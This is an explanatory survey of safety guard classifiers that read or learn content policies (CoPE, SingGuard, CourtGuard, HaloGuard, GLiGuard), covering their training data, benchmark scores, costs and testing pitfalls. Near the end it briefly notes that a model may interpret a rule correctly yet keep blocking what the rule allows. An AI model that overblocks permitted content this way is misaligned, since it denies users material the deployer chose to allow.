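The guard in *CoPE* was trained on policies that contradict one another. For each of seven kinds of harm, the developers wrote a moderate policy and four variations ranging from highly permissive to extremely strict. For some harms they also made smaller changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate speech policy. The same text could violate one version and be acceptable under another, so the guard couldn't succeed by memorising which texts look bad.

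To label the pairs, the developers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning. A labelling system based on GPT-4 applied both wordings to the same texts, and people reviewed only the texts on which the labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. This saves reviewers a lot of reading, but they would not see a harm that the system missed under both wordings.

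The test used policy versions and texts that the guard had not trained on. These are the F1 scores on the developers' own data:

| Kind of harm | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

These policies were new versions of familiar ones and didn't cover new kinds of harm. The test labels also came from the same labelling process as the training labels, so CoPE may have learned how that process applies policies. Its advantage nearly disappeared on Ethos, a public hate speech benchmark whose labels came from elsewhere. CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84% there, and Llama Guard 3 had 83%.

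SingGuard's training covers more kinds of policy. Bai and colleagues paired examples with the full policy, a few of its rules, a single rule, or rules they had merged or reworded, and determined the correct answer again for each pairing. They also edited rules by adding exceptions or widening their scope. Models checked the resulting pairs, and the team discarded inconsistent ones or sent the rule back for revision. The finished dataset has about 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 that include images.

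More than a million examples include written reasoning, in which a teacher model goes through the policy rule by rule. The final answer names the first rule that the content breaks. For the neighbour prompt, that could be hate under one ordering of the rules and physical harm under another. SingGuard's output format allows several rules, but these examples would teach it to name one. This doesn't affect the verdict, since one broken rule makes the text unsafe.

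### Policy readers without new training

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) avoids training. The system searches the policy documents for the passages most relevant to a text. One copy of a language model argues that the text breaks the policy, and another defends it. After two rounds, a third copy scores the text from 1 to 3 on rule-breaking and from 1 to 3 on practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", 4 means "borderline", and anything lower means "safe".

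The researchers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, a much larger change of subject than any in CoPE's test. They tested the system on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, but with so few edits the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

The scoring rule limits how closely the system can follow a policy. A text that clearly breaks a rule but poses no danger scores 4 (3 + 1), which is borderline. A dangerous text that breaks no rule gets the same score, so a deployer who switches off a dangerous category would still see borderline verdicts. The search for relevant passages might also return several about a text's most obvious harm and none about its second.

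Suleymanov and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reads a policy and reasons about it before answering. The averages cover eight safety datasets:

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss (20B), a general model with a simple prompt | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard, with a fixed policy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CourtGuard, using gpt-oss (20B) | 0.87 | 0.86 |

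On these datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a policy, did no better than WildGuard, which has a fixed one. But the datasets contain ordinary harmful and harmless texts that suit WildGuard's policy, so the comparison doesn't show which guard would do better after a deployer changed the rules.

### HaloGuard's constitution and GLiGuard's label lists

The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 used a written policy, which they call a constitution, to generate about 1.26 million training prompts. The guard doesn't take the constitution as input when it classifies a prompt, so editing the constitution changes nothing until someone generates new data and retrains the guard. A deployer can ignore one of the guard's categories without retraining, but each prompt has only one main category, so ignoring the hate category could let a hateful threat through. The later HaloGuard 2.0 takes a policy text as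 input.

GLiGuard takes a list of category names along with the text and computes a separate score for each category. In principle, a deployer can turn off the hate category by leaving it out of the list. But Zaratiana and colleagues trained the guard on one category per harmful text. If a hateful threat was labeled "hate" in training, the guard learned to give it a low violence score, and removing hate from the list doesn't raise that score.

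Shortening the list of categories doesn't change what GLiGuard's separate verdict measures, because its training labels recorded harm in general rather than violations of a particular list. A deployer who wants to allow hateful content has to turn the verdict off and use the category scores. Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests with other category lists to future work.

### The cost of checking several policies

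Checking each policy separately multiplies the work. CoPE takes under 0.2 seconds for one yes-or-no check on a data-centre graphics card. Checking 14 policies in a row would take up to 2.8 seconds, which is a long wait if the chatbot can't reply until the guard has finished. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware.

Putting all the rules into one request is faster than checking each one separately, but Bai and colleagues say it is less reliable because unrelated rules make the model miss violations. They don't report how much accuracy drops. They put the text before the rules and keep the rules from influencing one another, so the model processes the text once and checks each rule as if it were the only one. With 30 rules, this made the smallest version of SingGuard more than five times as fast.

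Reasoning takes more compute than reading extra rules. SingGuard took 0.43 seconds per example when it answered immediately and 7.28 seconds when it reasoned through the rules first. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the changed policies only from 72.0% to 74.2%. A mixed version, which reasons only when its first answer is uncertain, reached 73.8% in 0.67 seconds and would suit most deployers better. CourtGuard needs at least five model calls for each text, two for each round of debate and one for the judge.

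GLiGuard needs the least compute of these guards because it scores all 14 categories in one pass. It took 26 milliseconds for a short text and 73 milliseconds for a text of about 1,000 tokens. This speed makes it practical to check many categories, but only if the model has learned from its training labels to recognise them together.

### Do policy-reading models make category labels unnecessary?

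If a model can read any policy and apply it correctly, a deployer has little reason to store category labels. *CoPE* argues similarly that an organisation can change its standards by editing a document instead of collecting new data and retraining a classifier. The argument is strongest when a new policy splits a category. Old labels that group threats with instructions for violence can't separate the two, but a deployer can write a definition for each and have the guard apply both. General models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o, so a deployer can probably now get better results without any training than the scores in *CoPE*'s comparison suggest.

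Developers still need correct answers for the pairs they use to train and test the guard. If those answers are wrong, a more capable model can learn the errors more accurately. A deployer who uses a general model without training it still has to test whether it follows the new policy, because a model can interpret a rule correctly but keep blocking what the rule allows.

Single-label data can make a guard's test results misleading after a policy change. Suppose a deployer stops prohibiting hate and tests the guard on 500 texts labeled only as hateful, expecting "safe" for all of them. If 50 also contain a threat that the policy still forbids, a guard that judges every text correctly will score only 90%. A guard that ignores the threats will score 100%, and the deployer may choose it for that reason.

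A useful test would include texts with only hate, only a threat, both, and neither. The old single labels don't distinguish texts with only hate from those that also contain a threat. For each text labeled hateful, an annotator can decide whether it breaks any remaining rule, rather than relabel it for every category. At half a minute each, 200 texts would take less than two hours.
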